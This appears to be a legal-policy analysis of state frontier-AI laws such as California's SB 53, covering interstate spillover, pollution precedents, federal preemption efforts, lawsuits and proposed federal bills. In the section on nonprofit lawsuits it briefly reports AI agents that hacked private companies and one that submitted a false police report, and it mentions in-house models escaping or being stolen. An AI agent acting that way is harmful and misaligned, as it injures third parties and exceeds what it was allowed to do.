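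Kavanaugh's prediction fits AI better than it fits pork, because an AI developer usually charges one national price. If it raised that price to cover compliance, customers in Ohio would pay more along with those in California. Competition from smaller developers with lighter legal duties might limit the increase, and a company can't charge more for a service it keeps free. Shareholders would therefore probably bear part of the cost. CCIA's estimate assumes that contractors pass their compliance costs on to the federal government.

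In the illustration above, a developer with ten million paying customers could recover its $25 million by charging each of them $2.50 more a year. Ohioans could fairly complain about paying for a rule they didn't choose, but a court probably wouldn't call that amount clearly excessive.

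## Whether unregulated development also harms other states

Critics of SB 53 ask why people in Ohio should live with rules made in California. The same question applies when California makes no rules. If a San Francisco company's model helps someone shut down an Ohio hospital's computers, or start an epidemic that reaches Ohio, California's decision not to regulate the company has affected people who can't vote there. On this view, a state where developers build frontier models affects the rest of the country whether or not it regulates them, so spillover alone can't be a reason against regulating.

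Writers on AI have mostly made only parts of this argument. Bommasani and colleagues came closest to making it in full when they wrote that frontier AI's risks could have "far-reaching consequences for the state and beyond" and that California had a responsibility to address them. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, warned that if only the states with the most money and expertise oversee AI well, other states may be more exposed to its dangers.

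Some opponents of state regulation accept part of the argument. Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, defended the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but wrote that mistakes of both over-regulation and under-regulation "can cascade across the entire economy". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared California's rules on automated decisions to a laboratory accident. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason. His comparison applies at least as well to a dangerous model as to a statute, and American courts have some experience with disputes over actual fumes that cross state lines.

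### Sewage and smelter fumes

Illinois built a canal that reversed the flow of a river, sending Chicago's sewage towards the Mississippi instead of Lake Michigan. Missouri sued, saying the sewage would poison its drinking water. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that an independent Missouri could have negotiated with Illinois and, if that failed, gone to war. The states had given up both options when they joined the Union, so the federal government had to offer them another remedy, which the Court found in its own power to hear disputes between states. Missouri later lost because it couldn't prove that the contamination came from Illinois's sewage rather than its own, according to Legal Planet's *The Supreme Court’s Earliest Pollution Cases* (2022).

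Georgia did better against two copper companies whose works stood just across the border in Tennessee. Their sulphur dioxide was killing Georgia's forests, orchards and crops. Georgia asked Tennessee to stop them, without success, and sued in 1904. It dropped the case when the companies agreed to stop roasting ore in open heaps. The companies then used tall chimneys, which Georgia believed carried the gas even further, so it sued again.

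In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by joining the Union, the states "did not thereby agree to submit to whatever might be done". Georgia could have an injunction once the companies had had a reasonable time to finish building equipment to control their fumes. Holmes recognised that closing the works might be a disaster for people outside Georgia, but he thought the Court had to accept that if Georgia insisted on its rights. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1915), the Court barred one of the companies from operating except on the Court's terms.

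These cases give California some support, because Holmes thought a state's demand for protection could be legitimate even if outsiders would pay for it. But Georgia asked a court to stop proven damage on its own land, whereas SB 53 regulates companies before any such damage occurs.

The cases also do not require a state to regulate. Missouri sued over a canal run by a public agency of Illinois, and the Court stressed that the harm came from "state action". Georgia sued the companies, not Tennessee. The Court dismissed an earlier suit in which Louisiana accused a Texas health officer of using quarantine rules to take trade from New Orleans. Louisiana also complained that the governor had let the rules stand, but the Court did not think this made them an act of Texas. Ohio would therefore have little chance of suing California for failing to pass an AI law.

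International law comes closer to imposing such a duty. In the *Trail Smelter* case, a Canadian smelter had polluted land in the United States. According to Legal Planet, the tribunal knew of the American pollution cases and held that a country must prevent its inhabitants from causing serious harm in another country. The *Missouri* and *Georgia* decisions do not impose that duty on American states.

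Ohio could more plausibly follow Georgia's example and sue the developer. But the 1901 opinion said a court should stop a threatened nuisance only if the evidence shows the danger is "real and immediate". Georgia could point to dead trees, whereas Ohio would have to prove that a model was about to help someone cause an epidemic. By the time it had that proof, a lawsuit would probably be too late.

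### Cross-border risk in 2026

The best recent evidence of risk to other states concerns cyberattacks. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly find vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Hospitals and banks in every state use those systems, so a thief who copied the model's weights from a data centre in Indiana could attack targets in Ohio or Maine. Even the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation, briefly considered requiring a government review before such models went on sale, but it settled for a voluntary arrangement.

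The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence of actual harm to outsiders. The evidence on epidemics is weaker because it concerns what models might help people do and includes no comparable incident.

### Local preferences and national effects

A standard argument in economics, made by Wallace Oates in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), is that if a policy affects only the people of one area, local governments will usually do better than a central government that imposes the same policy on everyone. One town can pay for more parks while its neighbour chooses lower taxes. The argument weakens as more of the effects fall on outsiders, because a local government has little reason to consider their gains and losses. A central government can consider everyone's, but it may have to ignore differences in what people want.

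In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) applied this reasoning to AI. They thought states could often judge local uses better, such as assessing mortgage applications. But developing a large model has high upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer, and the finished models are fairly similar, which are features of a national market. Fu and Phillips-Robins treated the balance between state and federal authority as a matter of degree.

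Catastrophic risk also makes it hard for states to satisfy different preferences. Texans might accept more risk than Californians in return for faster progress, but Texas can't choose that risk for Texans alone, because an epidemic that began there could spread to California.

### An illustration

Suppose a state passes a law only when its own share of the benefits exceeds its own share of the costs. The benefits are the disasters that the law prevents, and each state's share of them is roughly proportional to its population. The costs are lost profits, jobs and tax revenue, and delays for customers, and many of them may fall where the developers are. The numbers below are invented, except that 12 percent and 6 percent are close to California's and New York's shares of the US population.

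| | State with many developers | State with no developers |
|---|---|---|
| National benefit of the proposed law | 100 | 100 |
| National cost | 60 | 150 |
| State's share of the benefit | 12% | 6% |
| State's share of the cost | 50% | 3% |
| Benefit to the state | 12 | 6 |
| Cost to the state | 30 | 4.5 |
| State's decision | Rejects the law | Passes the law |
| Effect on the country | Misses a net gain of 40 | Suffers a net loss of 50 |

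With these shares, the state with many developers would pass a law only if the national benefit were more than about 4.2 times the national cost, so it turns down a law that would help the country. The state with no developers would pass a law whenever the national benefit was more than half the national cost, so it passes one that would hurt the country. A state's interests match the country's only when its share of the national benefit equals its share of the national cost.

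The concentration of developers in California therefore pushes that state towards too little regulation and states without developers towards too much. Perault and Ramaswamy describe only the second danger when they complain that state AI laws impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh the local benefits. That danger is real, and Fu and Phillips-Robins give a possible example from another industry. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, although experts broadly agreed that such food posed no extra risk. Food manufacturers across the country would have borne much of the cost. Congress overrode the law less than a month after it took effect.

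### How well the illustration fits

The 50 percent figure is probably too high for California. Google and Meta have shareholders across the country, and customers everywhere lose out if a model arrives late. Suppose the loss of local jobs and taxes falls entirely on California, and the country shares the rest of the cost of 60 in proportion to population. If the local loss is 10, California bears that plus 12 percent of the other 50, or 16 in total, and still rejects the law. If the local loss is 5, California bears 11.6 and passes it. The result depends on the local loss, which nobody has measured.

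California's passage of SB 53 is weak evidence against this idea, because the law costs the state very little, and even a state with many developers will pass such a law. SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a better test.

In his veto message, Newsom noted how many leading AI companies were based in California, and he worried about holding back innovation. He objected mainly to the bill's design, which covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He thought this could give the public false confidence while smaller models became just as dangerous. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that it might need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it relied on evidence.

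Taken at face value, these reasons have little to do with the state's share of the costs. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models, so the objection about size can't have been decisive. The clearest difference between the two bills is how much they required of developers. This weakly supports the illustration. By then Newsom had also received the report he had requested from Bommasani and colleagues' working group, so he may have had better evidence. The illustration also treats a state as a single decision-maker, but California's legislature and governor disagreed in 2024.

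States without large developers fit this pattern less well. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, and Illinois requires audits that California doesn't. But New York dropped its ban before the law took effect, and most states have no frontier AI law. Some may be content to leave regulation to California, since they also benefit from any safety it provides. Others hope to attract the industry. A Utah senator feared that a frontier AI bill would drive the state out of "the AI innovation business," though the state didn't yet have many AI companies to lose.

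### Who speaks for outsiders

Frazier objects that people in Ohio have no vote when California passes a law, but developers that lobby against delays unintentionally represent the interests of customers in Ohio.

When California declines to act, the people in Ohio whom a disaster might hurt also have no vote there. Californians who face the same danger share their interests, but each has little reason to lobby over a small risk spread among millions of people, while a developer facing large costs has a strong reason to. Advocacy groups offset some of this imbalance, as they did by sponsoring SB 53. Proposing a law can also make developers' opposition public. Rubenstein observed that SB 1047 led OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to oppose binding rules after they had expressed support for government oversight in Congress.

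The courts also treat regulation and its absence differently. A company can challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, but nobody can use that doctrine to challenge a veto. Judges can therefore protect Ohio from some of California's laws, but not from the effects of California's failure to pass a law.

Critics of state regulation reasonably answer that Ohio can protect itself. Georgia could not regulate a smelter in Tennessee, but Ohio can require a safety report before a developer sells a model to Ohioans, much as New York has done. Ohio can't protect itself this way if California regulates too much, because a looser Ohio law doesn't release a developer from California's. For models on the market, then, other states can correct too little regulation in one state more easily than too much.

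This answer fails for models that a company uses only in-house. States where the developer does not work on such a model have very little power over it, but they can still be harmed if it escapes or is stolen. The July attack involved experimental models of this kind. The developer's home state has the clearest authority over them, so the argument that its inaction also harms other states is strongest here.

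### The reply that Congress should decide

Opponents of state laws can accept nearly all of this and conclude that frontier AI needs a federal rule. Stout wrote that existential risks are much better suited to Congress, which can weigh the economy, national security and foreign policy together. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* makes the same point, as did Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his state's frontier AI bill.

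The economic argument for federal regulation is right, because Congress represents both the people who would suffer from a disaster and those who would pay to prevent it, wherever they live. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that federal agencies can attract the technical experts needed to evaluate and govern AI development far more easily than states can. Pollution law also moved toward regulation by Congress. According to Legal Planet, the Supreme Court eventually held that the Clean Water Act had replaced judge-made rules on water pollution between states.

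However, the argument supports a federal rule, not a ban on state rules with nothing in their place. Stout defended such a ban, arguing that waiting for better information is valuable when mistakes are harmful and hard to undo. But a catastrophe is also hard to undo, so the same reasoning can favour early precautions.

He also cited a 2004 law that temporarily stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from writing new safety rules to protect the crew and passengers of commercial spacecraft. Those people had chosen to fly, whereas someone in Ohio who catches an engineered disease has not agreed to the risk.

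*The Federalist's Dilemma* (Razis and Cooper, 2025) proposes letting AI companies and their customers choose in a contract which state's law applies, so that states would compete to write efficient rules. This could work when the customer bears the risk, as with a faulty product, but it would do little for victims of a cyberattack who had never signed a contract with the developer.

A single federal rule can also be a bad one, and its mistakes would apply in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation more than safety requires. They also pointed out that a state may legislate partly to force Congress to act. Until Congress acts, the choices of a few states, including the choice to do nothing, will largely determine how much protection other states have against models that developers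 never release.

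## Attempts to remove the laws through courts and federal agencies

While Congress has argued over a national rule, the Trump administration and Elon Musk's xAI have tried to remove state AI laws by other means. Their efforts have mostly not affected the frontier laws. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and there was no sign that anyone had sued to block them.

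### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he wrote that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" but gave no example. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and he objected that it might force AI models to give false answers, not that it regulated beyond Colorado's borders.

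A draft of the order that leaked in November criticised SB 53 alongside the Colorado law, dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion", and implied that the laws' supporters were using fear to get rules that suited them. None of these passages is in the signed order. Bullock, who compared the two texts, thought the change lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The signed order doesn't exempt SB 53, though, and it leaves the Commerce Department to decide which state laws are "onerous".

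Trump gave several agencies a part in the campaign:

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Did so on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Still missing in June |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11 | Still missing in June |
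| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed a statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |

None of this cancels a state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and Trump did not claim that his order overrode any state law. Overriding one takes a federal statute, or a rule from an agency that Congress has given that power. For example, when Congress wanted a single national market in air travel, it barred the states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts that statute with the task force, which can remove a state law only by persuading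 a judge. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and the order did not excuse OpenAI or Google from any of the law's duties.

### The missing list and the broadband money

Commerce had until March 11 to publish its list, and some websites wrongly report that it did so on that date. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had announced nothing, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported in June that the list still hadn't appeared. The department had therefore not officially called any frontier law onerous by then.

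The threat to withhold money depends on the list. In 2021, Congress created a $42.45 billion programme to extend fast internet access. Bullock cites an estimate that states would have more than $21 billion of it left for purposes other than building networks. Trump told Commerce to deny this remainder to the listed states "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The law may not allow much, because Congress set a formula for dividing the money and gave Commerce no obvious power to withhold it over an unrelated policy. The administration argues that conflicting AI laws endanger broadband projects. Bullock finds this implausible because a transparency rule for AI companies has no realistic effect on laying cable.

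States won a similar case in November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute protects the government more than the transport laws did. It lets a court overturn a decision only for something like fraud or corruption, so states would first have to persuade a judge that this standard doesn't apply. Bullock thought that they had a decent chance but that nobody could be sure.

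The threat could work without reaching court, because a state might drop an AI bill to avoid losing the money for several years. But Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out that small conservative states with large rural populations need these funds, while California and New York can afford to lose them. The threat could therefore deter Utah or Mississippi from regulating while leaving SB 53 in place, which would make California's standard more dominant.

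Commerce has been slow to tell states how they may spend the remaining BEAD money, including states that don't regulate AI. Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on April 22 that guidance would be ready within two months, but Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026) reported at the end of June that it still wasn't ready.

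The FCC's task concerns reporting and disclosure, which make up most of SB 53, so in theory it is the biggest threat to that law. But the FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI models are not telecommunications services. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of overriding state AI laws, studied the FCC's powers and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The administration's most effective method has been lobbying state lawmakers, which is simpler because no judge or agency has to agree. It stopped Utah's frontier AI bill by telling state senators that it opposed the bill.

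### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that applies the ban to AI companies that steer their models' answers without telling users. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a company could face enforcement even if it altered the answers to comply with a state law. It would then have to choose between breaking the state law and risking FTC enforcement, and it could ask a court to hold that federal law overrides the state law.

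The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Bullock raised more specific objections in December 2025, before the FTC had written anything. He argued that a policy statement usually can't override state law by itself, and that, as far as he could tell, the FTC had never used the ban on deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law. He also argued that a company doesn't deceive its users if it tells them enough about the steering.

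That last objection seems decisive, because the FTC is targeting only *undisclosed* steering. A company could satisfy both governments by obeying the state and disclosing what it had done.

The statement barely applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 does not dictate a model's answers. A developer might promise in its safety framework that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, but a model that openly refuses is not giving a false answer.

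### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI went to court first. In December 2025 it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. xAI argued that the law would expose its trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was vague and forced it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

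*xAI v. Bonta* is the closest there is to a court test of SB 53, because it also concerns a California disclosure law that binds developers wherever they train their models. But xAI's arguments were about trade secrets and free speech, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether California is regulating conduct in other states.

*xAI v. Weiser* did raise that question. Colorado's SB 24-205 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when AI influenced decisions such as hiring or lending. The law protected any Colorado resident, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, objected that it therefore applied even when those residents dealt with businesses in other states. If someone from Denver applied for a job in Texas and the employer used xAI's Grok model to screen applicants, Colorado's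 law might apply. xAI said it was incorporated in Nevada, was headquartered in California and had no offices in Colorado. It argued that Colorado was directly regulating work done entirely outside the state, and that the law's burdens far outweighed its local benefits under *Pike*.

The Texas job is a good example of a state reaching too far. The argument is weaker as an attack on the whole law, because xAI also said that Grok had many registered users in Colorado, and protecting residents from a product sold to them in their own state is ordinary state regulation.

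The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court agreed. This was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department argued that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported. It did not adopt xAI's commerce claims.

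The Justice Department may have relied on equal protection instead of the Commerce Clause for a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private suit about equal protection, and no such provision exists for the Commerce Clause. The choice therefore doesn't prove that the department doubts the commerce argument. But an equal protection claim would not work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because they don't ask developers to treat any group of people differently. The administration has not yet made an argument in court that would work against a frontier law.

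No one won the Colorado case. The two sides and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend it because the legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law. On May 14, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decisions.

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it probably wasn't the main reason it acted. Governor Jared Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed the original law in 2024, and Philip Weiser, the attorney general whom xAI sued, had called it "really problematic". The officials behind SB 53 have not shown similar reluctance, and Newsom has been asking his agencies how to strengthen it.

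### A freeze by court order

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They want a freeze on the development of more advanced models, according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. No state legislature has imposed such a freeze. The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices that doesn't mention AI. They also call the companies' work a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of the whole community.

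If the groups won, Ohio would stop getting new models because of a decision made in San Francisco. Critics make the same complaint about SB 53, but the effect here would be far larger, and not even Californians would have voted for it.

The companies could raise most of the same constitutional objections, because a state acts through its courts as well as its legislature. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had punished BMW for selling repainted cars as new. The Supreme Court wrote that a state can exercise its power through a jury verdict as well as a statute, and that Alabama could not punish BMW to change conduct that was lawful in other states. The companies could also cite *Sullivan v. Oracle*, in which California's highest court refused to apply this Unfair Competition Law to overtime worked outside California. They would argue that the training happens in Texas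 and Indiana, and the groups would reply that the executives who order it mostly work in the Bay Area.

As private plaintiffs, the groups must first show that the practice caused them to lose money or property before they can use the Unfair Competition Law. They may be able to do so, because California's courts have accepted an organisation's diverted staff time as such a loss.

Part of their evidence is warnings from the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25 percent. Such remarks are embarrassing, but they are guesses about the future, and a judge would want much more before halting an industry. The incidents in the complaint are better evidence, and include AI agents that hacked private companies and one that submitted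 a false police report. But they support an order to improve testing more readily than an order to stop.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, asks for something closer to that. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

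Other states have this power too. Florida has no frontier AI law and none of the leading developers' headquarters. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

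Granting Florida's motion would give a Florida judge more control over the national product than SB 53 gives any California official. Striking down SB 53 would not prevent such suits.

### What a challenge to SB 53 would need

A large developer would find it easiest to get into court. As xAI argued in Colorado, a company can challenge a law without first breaking it if the law arguably covers its conduct and the company reasonably fears enforcement. A trade association could sue for its members, as the pork producers did. The Justice Department could also sue, but Bullock expected it to have "slim pickings" until there were federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

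Ohio would probably lack standing to challenge SB 53, meaning the right to bring the case. Missouri and five other states sued over California's rules on the living conditions of hens whose eggs are sold there. The Ninth Circuit held in *Missouri ex rel. Koster v. Harris* (2017) that the states lacked standing because the egg farmers could sue for themselves and the predicted effect on egg prices was speculative. An Ohio hospital that had waited longer for a model might have a slightly better chance, but it would have to prove that SB 53 caused the delay. The out-of-state users on whose behalf critics object to the law are therefore among the least able to challenge it.

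Most of the developers that could sue have chosen not to. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to add to it. xAI is the most likely challenger because it has already sued over two state AI laws. But in its Colorado lawsuit it stressed that its headquarters were in California, which would weaken a challenge to SB 53.

#### The evidence

The pork producers lost before they could present evidence, so a developer challenging SB 53 would need to make specific claims in its complaint. It would have to identify a model that the law had delayed or changed, how long any delay lasted, and what customers in other states lost. The cost of work that the company was already doing, or that European rules require, wouldn't help its case.

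Such a complaint would be awkward to write. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so a judge would ask why the company hadn't changed the promise causing the problem. The company might also have to explain which test results made it hold the model back. California could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the danger is real.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a company that has complied with it for nearly a year would also struggle to convince a judge that it needs an emergency order.

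#### The claim

On that record, a *Pike* claim or a discrimination claim would probably fail. An extraterritoriality claim might exempt a developer with few ties to California, but the law would stay in force for other developers.

A free-speech claim looks more promising than any of these. SB 53 requires companies to publish statements about risk, and the Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of laws like that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires disclosures about the safety of a company's own product, not its views on a political controversy. It also lets developers redact trade secrets, which weakens xAI's other argument against the training-data law. Still, Trump ordered Commerce to look for state laws that compel disclosures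 in violation of the First Amendment, so the administration has evidently noticed this possible challenge.

A developer bringing a First Amendment claim would not have to prove any harm to another state, such as Ohio. But winning would not help those who want Congress to write the same rules, because the First Amendment limits Congress too.

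## What Congress could enact in place of the state laws

Kevin Frazier thinks states should not regulate how companies develop AI, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the best-known state law that does. Both accept that Congress could replace SB 53 with a national rule, but they disagree about what that rule should contain and how much states could add to it. Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers models that companies sell in every state.

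Congress could set a federal *ceiling*, which bars states from demanding more than federal law does, or a federal *floor*, which sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. It could also bar state laws without writing a rule of its own, or bar them only for a few years. Or it could leave them in place and require each government to accept what a developer has already filed with another. Illinois's annual audits are a good test of these designs because no other state requires them and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

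### A moratorium with no federal standard

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have put nothing in place of the state laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), opposed it. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) wrote that the Senate version would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium.

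Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, said in September 2025 that the idea was "not at all dead". President Trump backed the failed attempt to revive it through the defence bill that autumn, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

The advantage of a moratorium over the other designs is that Congress could pass it without first agreeing on how to regulate AI. It would stop state requirements from piling up while legislators learned more. But it would also remove much of the pressure to write a federal law. Developers now have a reason to support a national standard, because it could free them from several state ones. A ten-year moratorium would give them that relief without a national standard.

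Under a moratorium, Illinois's audits would not begin, and California couldn't enforce SB 53. Developers could still follow their voluntary safety policies, but no state could use a frontier AI law to enforce those policies. People in Ohio would no longer be affected by California's rules, but they would also lose any protection those rules give them.

### The three-year ban in the June 2026 draft

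On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens after a company deploys a model.

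Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired its ban on state laws with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The duties and the ban would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

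If Congress had passed this draft at the end of 2026, the ban would have lasted until the end of 2029, and Illinois would have missed at least its first two years of audits. People in Ohio would still have been better off on audits, because federal audits would have taken place twice as often, but worse off on incident reports. The draft allowed 15 days to report an incident, as California does, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

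The expiry date is the best argument for a temporary ban on state laws. Developers would get a single rule quickly, and Congress would have to reconsider it once there was more evidence. If Congress then did nothing, the state laws would probably become enforceable again without a new vote. But the federal duties would lapse too, so a company could go from one federal rule to three state ones overnight. Avoiding that disruption would be a strong argument for renewing the ban, perhaps indefinitely.

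The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress in June worried instead that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their fear was reasonable because the draft's wording was vague.

### The FRONTIER Act's ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23. Some later reports describe its ban on state laws as lasting three years, but the July text has no expiry date for it.

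Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a state to "adopt or enforce" any measure that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The three areas are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the targeted laws.

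The bill would replace most of the state requirements it removed. Its annual audit requirement closely follows Illinois's, including the rules on auditors' independence and pay. Illinois's requirement would end, but developers would face almost the same one under federal law.

In several respects, the bill is stricter than any of the state laws:

- **Verification.** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were good enough, and to report at least every six months. Illinois's auditors check only whether a company has followed its own plan.
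- **Incidents.** Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which California said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, would probably have counted.
- **Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or in-house use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

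A federal emergency order could affect Ohioans far more than SB 53 has, but the official who issued it would answer to a president Ohioans can vote for, under a statute their representatives helped write. This is the strongest case for a ceiling, which would address the complaint about consent without leaving development unregulated.

Ohio would also gain access to developers' confidential incident reports, which any state attorney general could opt in to receive. It currently has no access to the reports that OpenAI sends to California. Any state attorney general could also sue to enforce the federal reporting and audit duties, although a suit by the US attorney general would put the state's case on hold.

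The bill's thresholds would partly fix a weakness in the state laws, which exempt well-funded start-ups with little revenue from their heaviest duties. The bill would classify a developer as "large" if, over three years, it had earned at least $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover many of those start-ups, but it would exempt a profitable company that had trained one frontier model cheaply, which the state laws cover.

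Supporters include Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, who praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, also wants Congress to pass it. He told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more guarded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

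Section 9(b) has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. SB 53 could therefore lose its force months before the federal duties replaced it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could do this by adding one sentence to the bill.

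A ceiling is also harder to correct than a state law. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The ceiling's three areas cover disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, which make up most of what current state laws require. They don't clearly cover a state law that dictates training data, or one that bans a company from releasing a model its own tests have shown to be dangerous. Section 9(b) would therefore block New York's 72-hour reporting rule but might not have blocked the release ban the state abandoned. A court could still decide that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the federal act. As worded, though, the clause most clearly blocks the state laws that affect Ohio least.

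### The floor in Trahan's November outline

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

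*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

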